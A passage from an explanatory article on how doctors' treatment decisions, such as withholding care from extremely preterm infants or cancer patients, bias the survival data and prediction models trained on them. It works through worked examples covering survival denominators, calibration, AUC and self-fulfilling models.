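| 24 weeks | 97.1% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| 25 weeks | 99.6% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 26 weeks | 99.8% | 81.4% | 81.6% |

Parents who hear that one in twenty babies born at 22 weeks survives may not realize that doctors tried to save only about one in five of the babies born that early.

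### One hospital, three survival rates

A hospital can report very different survival rates for the same births, depending on which infants it counts. Suppose 100 babies are born alive at 23 weeks in one hospital. Doctors treat 60, of whom 10 die in the delivery room. The other 50 reach intensive care, and 20 of them survive.

| Infants counted | Number | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
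| All live births | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Actively treated | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 50 | 20 | 40% |

For parents who want to know their baby's chance of survival if doctors try to save it, 33% is the closest of these figures. The 20% includes babies nobody tried to save, and the 40% leaves out babies who died even though doctors tried.

The gap can be much wider. *Treatment status of extremely premature infants* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports on 1,163 live births at 24 to 27 weeks in one hospital in Shandong, China. 849 infants died in the delivery room and 241 survived. Survival was 21% among all live births but 77% among the 314 infants who left the delivery room alive. Most of the 849 probably received no active treatment, since the American hospitals treated nearly all infants born at 24 weeks and more than half of those infants survived.

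Mixing these denominators can reverse a comparison between hospitals. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Factors associated with survival of extremely preterm infants* that 46.0% of 722 infants in a Chinese intensive care unit died, and compared this with a death rate of 79.3% in Shandong. But the Shandong figure covers all live births. Among infants who left the delivery room there alive, 73 of 314 (23%) died, half the rate in the first unit. Even that comparison may be unfair, because the Shandong doctors may have sent only the strongest infants to intensive care.

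### How much hospital policy explains

In the study by Rysavy and colleagues, four hospitals treated no infants born at 22 weeks, while five treated every infant born at 22 to 26 weeks. To measure how much this difference mattered, the researchers fitted two models of survival. Both estimated how much of the variation in survival was associated with the hospital, after adjusting for characteristics such as birth weight, sex and the mother's health. One of the models also included the hospital's rate of active treatment.

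For infants born at 22 or 23 weeks, including the treatment rate reduced the hospital's share of the variation in survival from 13% to 3%. Treatment rates therefore accounted for 78% of the difference in survival between hospitals (calculated before rounding). They also accounted for 75% of the difference in survival without severe impairment. At 24 weeks, they accounted for 22% of the difference in survival, and at 25 and 26 weeks, almost none.

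The 78% applies only to differences between hospitals, which made up about 13% of the total variation in survival. It is also partly arithmetic, since a hospital that treats no infants born at 22 weeks will have no survivors at that age. For prognosis, comparing survival among treated infants only is more useful. At 23 weeks, survival in the middle half of hospitals ranged from 10.3% to 32.1% for all infants, but only from 23.8% to 37.1% for treated infants.

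Other differences remained. Among hospitals that treated every infant born at 24 weeks, adjusted survival still ranged from 42.4% to 69.9%.

Doctors and families also seemed to round up an infant's age. At 22 and 23 weeks, they chose treatment more often for infants born in the last two days of a gestational week, although estimates of gestational age usually have a margin of error of at least five days. In a model trained on all births, part of the effect of this extra treatment would appear as an effect of the infant's maturity.

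### The NICHD estimator

The US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) provides an online tool that estimates outcomes for extremely preterm infants. Tyson, Parikh and colleagues built the first version from records of infants born at 22 to 25 weeks between 1998 and 2003 (*Intensive Care for Extreme Prematurity*, 2008). It uses gestational age, birth weight, sex, whether the birth was single or multiple, and whether the mother received corticosteroids, which help the baby mature. Being a girl, being a single baby, having had steroids and weighing 100 grams more each improved the outlook about as much as an extra week in the womb.

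Tyson and colleagues fitted the model only to the 3,702 infants who received mechanical ventilation, out of 4,446. Its AUC for death was 0.753, compared with 0.709 for gestational age alone.

Training on treated infants does not remove all the influence of hospital policy. Tyson and colleagues note that steroids appear to help partly because obstetricians give them when they are committed to saving the baby. In later data from Rysavy and colleagues, 27.8% of treated infants born at 22 weeks were exposed to steroids before birth, compared with 4.7% of untreated ones. The steroid input therefore reflects both the drug's effect and the hospital's wider effort.

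Girls were less likely to receive intensive care than boys with the same predicted chance of a good outcome. A model trained on all births would therefore understate the advantage of being a girl.

The current tool uses the same five inputs and data from nearly 5,000 infants born between 2006 and 2012. It gives separate estimates for actively treated infants and for all infants. It also shows the range of survival across American hospitals, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. In its 2020 announcement, *NIH-funded research team updates online tool for extremely preterm infant outcomes*, NICHD reported that the hospital of birth was as important as gestational age in determining the outcome.

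NICHD's *About the Data* groups the infants by the tool's own estimate of their chance of survival with treatment.

| Predicted survival with treatment | Infants | Actively treated | Survivors among treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or less | 63 | 0 | – |
| 6–10% | 284 | 6 | 0 |
| 11–20% | 282 | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| 21–40% | 596 | 523 | 155 (30%) |
| 41–60% | 988 | 976 | 478 (49%) |
| 61–80% | 1,601 | 1,599 | 1,173 (73%) |
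| Over 80% | 979 | 979 | 826 (84%) |

Survival estimates above 20% are based on hundreds of treated infants. Positivity almost completely fails for estimates below 10%, because doctors treated only 6 of those 347 infants. All six died, but the sample is so small that the true survival rate with treatment could be as high as 46%. The tool can still calculate a 4% chance for a very small baby, but only by extrapolating from larger, more mature ones.

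NICHD's researchers confirmed their findings in 77,000 infants from a larger network of hospitals. Two smaller checks used more recent births. In one, George Saade (2026), in *Poster Session 4*, tested the tool on 56 resuscitated infants from a trial that recruited between 2017 and 2021. The AUC was 0.75, but with so few infants the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 0.87. Survival was slightly higher than predicted.

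*Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool* (Kwok, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the NICHD tool to 2,577 infants in England and Wales. The tool had an AUC of 0.700 and predicted too many deaths. Care may have improved since 2012, but the British data also cover only infants admitted to neonatal units, while the NICHD tool predicts survival from birth. In the NICHD data, 9% of treated infants died on the day they were born, and some of them would never have reached a neonatal unit.

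### What newer models do with untreated infants

*Opportunities and Challenges of Prognostic Models for Extremely Preterm Infants*, a 2023 overview, cites a review that counted 144 models for predicting these infants' deaths, few of which doctors use.

Kwok and colleagues compared nine methods, including neural networks and random forests, using data on 25,902 infants born at 23 to 27 weeks. The best AUC was 0.757. They chose logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.746 and is easier to interpret.

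Kwok and colleagues warn that their data leave out infants who died before admission, which may underestimate the risk of death for the most immature infants. Some of these infants probably died despite treatment, while others received only comfort care. Excluding the first group makes the tool too optimistic, but excluding the second is appropriate for estimating the chance of survival with treatment. The model counts deaths after admission the same way whether or not doctors withdrew treatment.

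Kwok and colleagues judged the tool's usefulness by assuming that doctors would give comfort care to every infant whose predicted risk of death exceeded a certain threshold. They counted it in the tool's favor when such an infant had died and against the tool when the infant had survived. They found a benefit at thresholds from 10% to 70%. At a threshold of 10%, doctors would give comfort care to infants with almost a 90% chance of survival, which is hard to imagine anyone accepting. If doctors followed such a rule, the predictions would become self-fulfilling. Kwok and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the tool alone and call for more evaluation before doctors use it.

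Xia and colleagues' model has a more direct problem, because most of the deaths in their data followed a decision to stop treatment. Of the 332 infants who died, only 80 died in hospital despite active treatment. The other 252 died after their parents abandoned treatment and took them out of hospital. The study calls its outcome "in-hospital mortality" but counts all 332 deaths as events. The model's AUC on held-out infants was 0.953.

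The most influential predictor was surfactant, a substance that helps the lungs stay open. Infants who received it had much lower odds of death. But 97.9% of survivors received surfactant, as did 97.5% of the infants who died despite treatment. Only infants whose parents abandoned treatment had a lower rate, 86.5%. Surfactant may well save lives, but in these data its absence mostly identifies infants whose treatment stopped. The high AUC therefore does not show that the model can predict which infants would survive if treatment continued.

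The 2026 model in *A deep-learning approach to predict mortality in very-low-birth-weight infants* uses data only from infants treated in intensive care. Excluding other infants cannot correct for the choice of which infants to treat.

### Do treated infants give the right answer?

*Trends in Overall Mortality, and Timing and Cause of Death* comes from a hospital that actively treated every extremely preterm infant it admitted. It argues that survival rates that include many untreated infants could mislead parents into forgoing treatment, which is the problem Wilkinson described. Reporting survival separately for treated infants is a clear improvement.

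The survival rate of treated infants may still overestimate how many untreated infants would have survived with intensive care. Tyson and colleagues found that untreated infants tended to be smaller, sicker and less mature, even within the same risk category. They therefore used the treated infants' results to calculate an upper limit for survival if every infant had received intensive care. The observed survival rate among all infants is a lower limit, since it would be the true rate only if intensive care could not have saved any untreated infant.

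Applying this reasoning to the data from Rysavy and colleagues gives a range for survival under universal treatment of 5.1% to 23.1% at 22 weeks and 54.9% to 56.6% at 24 weeks. The choice of denominator changes the estimate by only 1.7 percentage points at 24 weeks but by 18 points at 22 weeks, where survival under universal treatment remains very uncertain.

Tyson and colleagues estimated that treating every infant born at 22 or 23 weeks would have produced up to nine more survivors per 100 infants treated, at most five of them without profound impairment. It would also have required at least 1,749 extra days in hospital and exposed infants to the suffering that intensive care can cause.

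These upper limits apply only to the care those hospitals provided at the time. The 2022 review *Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants* reports survival rates of 50% to 70%, even at 22 weeks, in individual centres with a consistently active approach. *Determinants of survival in extremely preterm infants born at 22–23 weeks* (Kurimoto, Tokuhisa and colleagues, 2025) covers 185 infants from one hospital between 2006 and 2023 in Japan, where active treatment at 22 weeks is common. About 65% of them survived. In the American data, about 32% of treated infants and 18% of all infants born at 22 or 23 weeks survived.

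Specialist centres may have more experience, and they may receive mothers whose babies have a better outlook. But the American rate could also underestimate survival with sustained treatment. Rysavy and colleagues counted an infant as treated after a single intervention, such as help with breathing through a mask, even if doctors stopped treatment soon afterwards. Including these infants lowers the treated group's survival rate.

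### Hospital policy as a natural experiment

Differences in hospital policy can help to separate the effect of treatment from the choice of whom to treat, because similar infants can receive different care depending on where they are born. In the American data, the hospital of birth accounted for 71% of the variation in active treatment at 22 weeks, after adjustment for the infants' characteristics.

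Suppose that two hospitals each have 100 live births at 23 weeks, with equally healthy infants.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Actively treated | 90 | 40 |
| Survivors | 30 | 16 |
| Survival among treated infants | 33% | 40% |

Hospital B has the higher survival rate among treated infants because it treats only the infants most likely to survive. But Hospital A treated 50 more infants and had 14 more survivors. If Hospital A would have treated every infant Hospital B treated, and the care was equally good, about 28% of those 50 extra infants survived. Neither hospital's survival rate among treated infants gives this figure. Statisticians call the 28% figure an instrumental-variable estimate, with hospital policy as the instrument.

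The estimate changes if Hospital A also provides better care. If Hospital A would have saved 18 of the 40 infants that Hospital B treated, instead of 16, then only 12 of Hospital A's 30 survivors came from the extra 50 infants, whose survival rate was 24%.

*Intensity of perinatal care for extremely preterm babies* describes an earlier French finding that infants born before 27 weeks were more likely to survive in hospitals with more intensive care around birth. The measure of intensity covered more than the decision to treat, so the hospitals may also have differed in skill. French hospitals all agree on active care from 27 weeks, so if the more intensive hospitals also have better survival at that age, something besides the decision to treat must explain it.

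The infants may also differ between hospitals. A woman may move to a specialist hospital before giving birth, but not if labour progresses too quickly. Parents who want all possible treatment may look for a hospital that will provide it. Rysavy and colleagues could not tell whether differences in treatment came from hospital policy, hospital culture or families' preferences.

Policy can affect which infants count as live births. According to *Changes in perinatal management and outcomes of extremely preterm infants*, Swedish regions with more intensive care had fewer stillbirths as well as fewer infant deaths. If active care before birth allows a frail infant to be born alive, and the infant then dies, the hospital's survival rate among live births falls even though its care was better. Counting every baby who was alive when labour began would help, but Rysavy and colleagues had too little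 data on stillbirths to do this.

Researchers can also compare the same hospital before and after a policy change, such as Sweden's 2016 national guidelines, which recommended that doctors consider active care from 22 weeks. This avoids comparing different hospitals, but other parts of newborn care may improve over the same years.

Differences in hospital policy are therefore an imperfect natural experiment. They are most useful at 22 and 23 weeks, where hospitals disagree most, and we can use them to estimate survival only for infants whom some hospitals treat and others do not. They provide no information about the 63 infants in the lowest NICHD group, because nobody treated them.

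### Trisomy 13 and 18

Babies with trisomy 13 or 18 have an extra copy of that chromosome. Many have serious heart defects, and most die within their first year, although some live for many years with severe disabilities. Doctors long described both conditions as lethal and often withheld surgery and intensive care for that reason. The resulting deaths appeared to confirm that the conditions were lethal.

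A diagnosis such as trisomy 18 can itself be the reason for limiting treatment. Positivity fails at any hospital that never operates on babies with trisomy 18. Rysavy and colleagues excluded infants with recognized syndromes or major malformations partly because these conditions might have influenced treatment decisions.

Looking only at children who had surgery creates a different error. Suppose half of the babies with one of these conditions die in their first month, and surgeons operate only on babies who reach three months. Babies who had surgery would live longer than the rest even if the operation did nothing, because they had already survived the most dangerous period. A fair comparison would start at three months and match each child who had surgery with a similar child of the same age who did not.

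### Withdrawal after newborn brain injury

Brain injury is often a reason to consider withdrawing treatment after it has begun. In extremely preterm infants, a common form is bleeding into the brain's ventricles. Xia and colleagues recorded severe bleeding in 143 infants. Of these, 49 survived, 16 died in hospital and 78 died after their parents abandoned treatment.

| | Severe bleeding | No severe bleeding |
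|---|---|---|
| Infants | 143 | 579 |
| Parents abandoned treatment | 78 (55%) | 174 (30%) |
| Survival, all infants | 34% | 59% |
| Survival, treatment not abandoned | 75% | 84% |

Severe bleeding appears to reduce survival by 25 percentage points among all infants, but by only 9 points among those whose parents did not stop treatment. The 25-point figure includes the effect of parents' decisions, but the 9-point figure is probably too low, because parents may have been more likely to stop treatment when the bleeding was worst. Neither figure measures how disabled the survivors were, which may have mattered more to the parents than the chance of survival.

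Full-term babies can also suffer brain damage from a lack of oxygen around birth. Doctors use brain scans and EEGs to judge the outlook, much as they do after cardiac arrest. A bad result can lead to withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment (WLST). A study that counts every such death as a correct prediction has the same hidden false positives as the adult studies.

Prediction models may add to this problem. In *External Validation of a Multimodal Model for Predicting Outcomes in Preterm Newborns*, Routier, Touati and colleagues (2025) tested a model of neurodevelopmental outcome on 104 extremely preterm infants and found an AUC of 0.859. They suggest it could guide decisions in the first 14 days after birth. Some families will still be deciding whether to continue treatment then, so anyone who tests the model after doctors start using it will need to know which deaths followed withdrawal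 of life-sustaining treatment.

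## Cancer: survival models that decide who is treated

When doctors limit treatment in intensive care, death usually follows within hours or days. Cancer patients can live for months or years after a decision against surgery or chemotherapy, and some would not have benefited from either. This makes a cancer death harder to attribute to a treatment decision, but these decisions still affect the survival times used to train models.

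Doctors choose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy and palliative care (relieving symptoms without trying to cure the disease) largely based on the same patient characteristics that survival models use as inputs. *Survival with primary lung cancer in Northern Ireland*, a study of everyone in the region diagnosed with the disease in one year, describes the sequence as selection, then treatment, then survival. Frail patients may die sooner both because they are frail and because doctors offer them less treatment. A model trained on the records includes both effects in its estimate of the effect of frailty.

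With Y = 1 now standing for survival to a certain date and A = 1 for giving the treatment, recorded survival is a weighted average of survival with and without treatment:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(A = 1 | X) × P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 1, X) + P(A = 0 | X) × P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0, X)

For withdrawal of life support, the second half of this sum was zero because the patients died. In cancer it can be large. If 50% of patients with a certain tumour survive six months with treatment and 30% without it, and doctors treat a random half of them, the records will show 40% survival, which is wrong for both options. *Fixing the Leaky Pipe*, an article on the use of prognostic models in cancer clinics, notes that patients and doctors want to ask "but what if I have this treatment?"

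The American Joint Committee on Cancer, which publishes a widely used staging manual, has a checklist for endorsing prognostic models. *From algorithms to action* points out that a model can satisfy this checklist even if it ignores treatment completely.

### A prostate cancer model with the surgery removed

*Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* (Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ignoring treatment matters for one cancer model. The study included 710 men in Turin whose prostate cancer had not spread to other organs at diagnosis. Surgeons removed the prostate in 302 men within six months, and the other 408 received different care, such as radiotherapy or hormone therapy. Within five years, the cancer had spread in 48 men, and 83 had died of other causes.

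Zugna and colleagues refitted an established model to all the men without including surgery as a predictor. The model was well calibrated for the whole group and had an AUC of 0.82 at five years, but it underestimated the risk for men who had not had surgery. The cancer spread in 34 of those 408 men (8%), compared with 14 of the 302 who had surgery (5%).

Men who do not have surgery may differ from those who do, so the researchers also simulated what would have happened if no one had surgery. They estimated how each man's monthly risks depended on his characteristics and on surgery, then simulated 7,090 patients without surgery.

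| Within five years | Actual patients | Simulated patients, no surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer spread | 6.8% | 7.4% |
| Death from other causes | 11.7% | 14.9% |

The model that ignored surgery did almost as well on the simulated patients (AUC 0.83) as a model fitted directly to them (0.84), and its calibration was only slightly worse.

In the actual records, men who had surgery died of other causes at a 61% lower rate. Surgeons probably chose healthier men, since removing a prostate is unlikely to prevent that many heart attacks and strokes. However, the simulation treats the difference as an effect of surgery. Too many of the men simulated without surgery may therefore die of other causes before their cancer has time to spread, which would make going without surgery look less dangerous. The estimated effect of surgery on spread was also very uncertain, ranging from a 68% lower rate to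 a 29% higher one, because there were only 48 cases.

Some researchers now build models that predict outcomes under each treatment option. Almossawi, Stephenton and colleagues did this for drug treatment of advanced lung cancer in *The development and validation of a risk score*. Such models have the same problem when trained on ordinary records. *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction* (2026) presents a model of who benefits from chemotherapy and acknowledges that doctors were more likely to give chemotherapy to patients with certain characteristics.

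### The Manchester score

Fewer than a quarter of patients with small cell lung cancer survive for more than a year. In *Pretreatment prognostic factors and scoring system in 407 small-cell lung cancer patients*, Cerny, Blair and colleagues (1987) tested 61 characteristics and built the Manchester score from the six that best predicted survival. A patient gets one point for cancer that has spread widely, one for difficulty with daily activities, and one for each abnormal blood level of lactate dehydrogenase, alkaline phosphatase, sodium or bicarbonate. A score of 0 or 1 means a good prognosis, 2 or 3 an intermediate one, and 4 or more a bad one. All the long-term survivors were in the good group, and nobody in the bad group lived for more than a year.

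All 407 patients received intensive chemotherapy, so the Manchester score largely avoids the problem that affects the ICH score for brain haemorrhage. Its predictions describe survival with intensive treatment, but the data contain no information about survival without it. A patient with five points might live for eight months with chemotherapy and two without, or eight months either way, and the score would be the same.

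Cerny and colleagues suggested using the score to design new treatment strategies and compare studies. Doctors have since found another use for it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues write that such scores are specifically intended to prevent overtreatment of patients with a bad predicted outcome, because treating them is assumed to be futile. *Treatment options for small cell lung cancer*, a 2010 review, reported that clinics frequently used the Manchester score to indicate prognosis. That does not show how often doctors withheld chemotherapy because of a bad score, which is the important figure. In *From simple scores to intelligent systems*, Cantale, Oresti and colleagues (2026) concluded that no validated score exists to guide decisions once the disease is extensive.

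The score still separates patients by risk. *Validation of the Manchester Score from a modern perspective* (Cunniffe, Blackhall and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 1,783 patients treated at one centre between 2013 and 2022. Its concordance, a version of the AUC for survival times, was about 0.7. Patients in the good-prognosis group typically lived two to six months longer than those in 1987, probably because treatment had improved. Even after the researchers updated the model, about a fifth fewer patients were alive at two years than it predicted.

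Updating the score could also introduce the bias that the original mostly avoided. The newer patients received routine care, and doctors may have given less treatment to the frailest. If so, some of the poor survival among patients with high scores is due to receiving less treatment. Cunniffe and colleagues plan to add treatment to the model using causal methods.

Hagmann, Zippelius and Rothschild (2022), in *Validation of Pretreatment Prognostic Factors and Prognostic Staging Systems*, found that the score also predicted survival in 92 Swiss patients who had a different kind of chemotherapy from the original group. They concluded that its value is apparently independent of treatment. Their result supports only the narrower conclusion that the score works under two kinds of chemotherapy, because neither group shows what happens to patients who have none.

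Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest a similar use for a newer survival model in *Prognostic nomogram for small-cell lung cancer patients with brain metastasis in China*. They say it could help doctors distinguish patients who would benefit from aggressive therapy from those better suited to supportive care. But treatment may still greatly benefit patients with a poor prognosis, and may be unnecessary for those with a good one.

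*Does chemotherapy improve survival outcomes in breast cancer survivors*, by contrast, recommends chemotherapy for high-risk patients with early lung cancer. It at least compares treatments within the risk groups. High-risk patients who had surgery and chemotherapy lived for a median of 118 months, compared with 82 months for those who had surgery without chemotherapy. But the study did not assign chemotherapy at random, so the patients who received it may have lived longer because they were fitter.

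### How a harmful model can become more accurate

Van Amsterdam and colleagues examined what happens when doctors give treatment only to patients with a good predicted outcome. They used mathematical proofs, simulations and a hypothetical example, and did not identify a real cancer model that shortened patients' lives in this way.

In the example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. It wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which are more dangerous, so the hospital stops treating those patients. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients whom radiotherapy does not help.

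Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive six months with radiotherapy and 30% without it.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
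| Survivors, all | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model makes only two different predictions, so its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better prediction and the share of non-survivors who had the worse one. Before the change, 70 of 120 survivors (58%) had slow-growing tumours and 50 of 80 non-survivors (63%) had fast-growing ones, giving an AUC of 0.60. Afterwards, both shares were 70% and the AUC rose to 0.70, even though 20 more patients died within six months. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think that the model had improved.

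Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful for a group if the group's outcomes are worse after doctors start using the model than before. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after doctors start using it. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it includes some models that improve outcomes. For example, if a hospital that treated nobody starts treating patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment works, those patients do even better and the AUC rises.

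The main result assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only one of two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, if treatment doesn't reduce survival in either group, giving it only to patients with better predicted survival always makes the model self-fulfilling. The model is also harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the treatment helped the group that no longer receives it.

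The AUC rises because only one group's treatment changes. Patients with a good prognosis fare as before while those with a bad prognosis do worse, so the gap between the groups widens and the model separates them more easily. This can happen however accurate the model was on past records, and even if radiotherapy works no better on fast-growing tumours. If it helped both groups equally, withdrawing it from the group with the bad prognosis would still shorten lives and raise the AUC. In simulations limited to treatments that help on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

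Suppose instead that the hospital had treated nobody at first, and used the model to start treating the patients with fast-growing tumours. Survival would rise from 50% to 60%, but the AUC would fall from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might abandon a policy that was saving lives.

When the three conditions hold, a change in AUC shows whether the model did harm, provided we also know the earlier policy and which patients the new policy treats.

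| Earlier policy | New policy treats | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Good prognosis only | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one | Good prognosis only | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone | Bad prognosis only | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one | Bad prognosis only | Harmful | Beneficial |

"Harmful" here refers only to the outcome the model predicts. The hospital in the example also spared 100 patients the side effects of radiotherapy. Some of them might have accepted a lower chance of surviving six months in exchange, but they could make that choice only if someone told them that the chance would fall from 50% to 30%. The model's 50% figure assumes treatment, and patients could easily mistake it for their chance without treatment.

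### Calibration before and after the model guides treatment

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal the problem. The model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but after the hospital stops treating them, only 30% do. *From algorithms to action* describes a similar model as still accurate once doctors use it, which is true of its ranking of patients but not of its predicted probabilities.

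Van Amsterdam and colleagues' second result is that a model can be calibrated both before and after it guides treatment only if, in each group, treatment did not change or had no effect on survival. If the predictions match survival at both times, each group's survival must not have changed. The change in survival is the change in the share of patients treated multiplied by the effect of treatment, so one of these must be zero. For fast-growing tumours, neither is zero, and survival changes by (0 − 1) × (0.50 − 0.30) = −0.20.

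They conclude that a model that is calibrated at both times is not useful for treatment decisions. Their own example can show that this goes too far. If the hospital instead stopped radiotherapy for the slow-growing tumours, survival would stay at 70% in that group and 50% in the other, so the model would remain calibrated. But the hospital would achieve its original aim, because 100 patients would avoid the side effects of a treatment that did not affect their survival. The proof shows that the model did not change the predicted outcome, but the model may still have improved patients' lives in other ways.

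The result undermines a common way of approving models. A hospital that finds good calibration after introducing a model may take this as proof that the model is helping patients live longer, when it means that survival has not changed. Poor calibration is just as ambiguous, because if a model leads doctors to give effective treatment to high-risk patients, fewer of them will die than it predicted.

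### More than two kinds of patient

Real cancer models use many patient characteristics, and doctors rarely treat all patients alike before they have a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, but simple calculations show which parts of their argument still hold.

Using the model can still lower survival and raise the AUC if doctors were treating only some patients beforehand. Suppose they had been treating a random half of the patients with fast-growing tumours, so that 40% of all patients with such tumours survived. Withdrawing treatment from the treated half would lower overall survival from 55% to 50% and raise the AUC from 0.65 to 0.70. The additional harm is smaller than if all of these patients had been treated, because half were already going without treatment.

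A third group of patients makes a bigger difference. Suppose a hospital first treats all of the following 100 patients, then uses a model to treat only the ten with the best prognosis.

| Group | Patients | Survivors, all treated | Survivors, only best group treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prognosis | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Middle | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Worst prognosis | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 39 | 19 |

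Twenty more patients die, but this time the AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.57, because the middle group now does worse than the group the model ranked below it. According to the earlier table, a falling AUC after this kind of policy change means the model was beneficial, so that rule fails with three groups. The basic warning still holds, because one example is enough to show that a good AUC does not prove a model is safe. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the rule only for checking past harm from models that hospitals introduced without a proper evaluation.

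The calibration result also becomes weaker with more characteristics, because different kinds of patients can share a prediction and calibration then applies only to their average. With just two groups, each has its own prediction, so calibration shows what happened to each. In an example from *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), a model predicts a risk of 80% for each of 10 men and 40 women. The true risk is 40% for the men and 90% for the women, so the average is 80% and the model looks perfectly calibrated, although its prediction is wrong for both groups.

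The effects of a change in treatment can cancel out in the same way. Suppose a model predicts 50% survival for two equally common kinds of patients, and radiotherapy helps one kind but harms the other. Stopping radiotherapy could lower survival to 30% in the first kind and raise it to 70% in the second. Average survival would still be 50%, so the model would stay calibrated even though survival had changed for both.

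### Mortality predictions that prompt conversations

Hospitals already use mortality predictions in cancer care to remind doctors to ask seriously ill patients what matters to them, which is a less drastic use than deciding who is treated. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 studies, 52 of them about cancer. Predicting death or survival was the most common aim, but only 21 of the studies described models that had reached prospective use or become part of clinical care.

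Manz, Zhang and colleagues tested such a system in a randomized trial with 20,506 patients at nine American cancer clinics (*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, 2023). The clinics started using it at different, randomly chosen times. An algorithm flagged patients whose predicted risk of death within six months was 10% or more. Doctors received a weekly list of flagged patients, a text message on the morning of each appointment and an email comparing their rate of serious illness conversations with their colleagues' rates.

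| | Before the prompts | With the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments with a conversation, flagged patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Appointments with a conversation, other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The increase in conversations is well established, but the trial could not isolate the algorithm's effect. Doctors also had more conversations with patients the algorithm had not flagged, perhaps because of the emails about their colleagues. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a 2024 trial of 4,450 high-risk patients, found a marginal improvement when both doctors and patients received prompts.

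The evidence on late chemotherapy is weaker. Only 24 patients in the comparison group received chemotherapy in their last two weeks of life. The odds were 30% lower with the prompts in the raw figures and 75% lower after adjustment for clinic and time period, so the estimated effect depends heavily on the adjustment. Among the flagged patients who died, the reduction was not statistically significant.

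The measure also includes only people who died, so it leaves out patients who continued chemotherapy and survived. Manz and colleagues describe the reduction as a decrease in low-value care, and for many patients it probably was. But if a conversation led someone to refuse a treatment that would have extended their life, their death would count the same as one where treatment would have been futile. The trial did not compare survival with and without the prompts, so it cannot show whether they shortened lives.

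A conversation is a safer response to a prediction than withholding treatment, because the patient can still choose more treatment. It also suits an uncertain prediction. About 65% of the flagged patients were still alive at the end of the trial, so a doctor who assumed a flagged patient was dying would usually have been wrong. The risk grows if doctors or families treat the flag as a reason to stop treatment. If a hospital later retrained the algorithm on these patients, it would be using outcomes that the algorithm's earlier predictions might have changed.

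## Intensive care: models retrained on outcomes they influenced

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The plan was to admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and treat the others as outpatients. One system, which learned simple rules from past records, produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

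Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the rule was true of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017) adds in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Keeping them out of hospital would have denied them the care that helped them survive.

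The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same pattern, they could see the coefficient for asthma and change it. The neural networks had almost certainly learned the pattern too, and nobody could check what other patterns of this kind they contained.

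Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analyzed data on 14,199 of the project's patients, 10.9% of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each characteristic, so doctors can inspect the curves one by one. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it again predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

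They suggest deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it by hand. Deleting it makes the model ignore asthma, which still underestimates the risk if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how patients with asthma fare without intensive care, but hospitals rarely withheld that care, so the records contain little information about this. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under usual care.

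### One alert in two hospitals

Effective treatment makes patients appear to be at lower risk than they would be without it, and limiting treatment makes them appear to be at higher risk than they would be with full treatment. A model already in use can cause either effect. Doctors treat patients differently because of its predictions, and the hospital then retrains the model on the resulting outcomes.

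Suppose two hospitals each admit 100 similar patients to intensive care every year, and 40 at each die under ordinary full treatment. Each hospital trains a model on these records and retrains it annually on the latest year's patients. The model sends an alert when the predicted risk of death is 30% or more.

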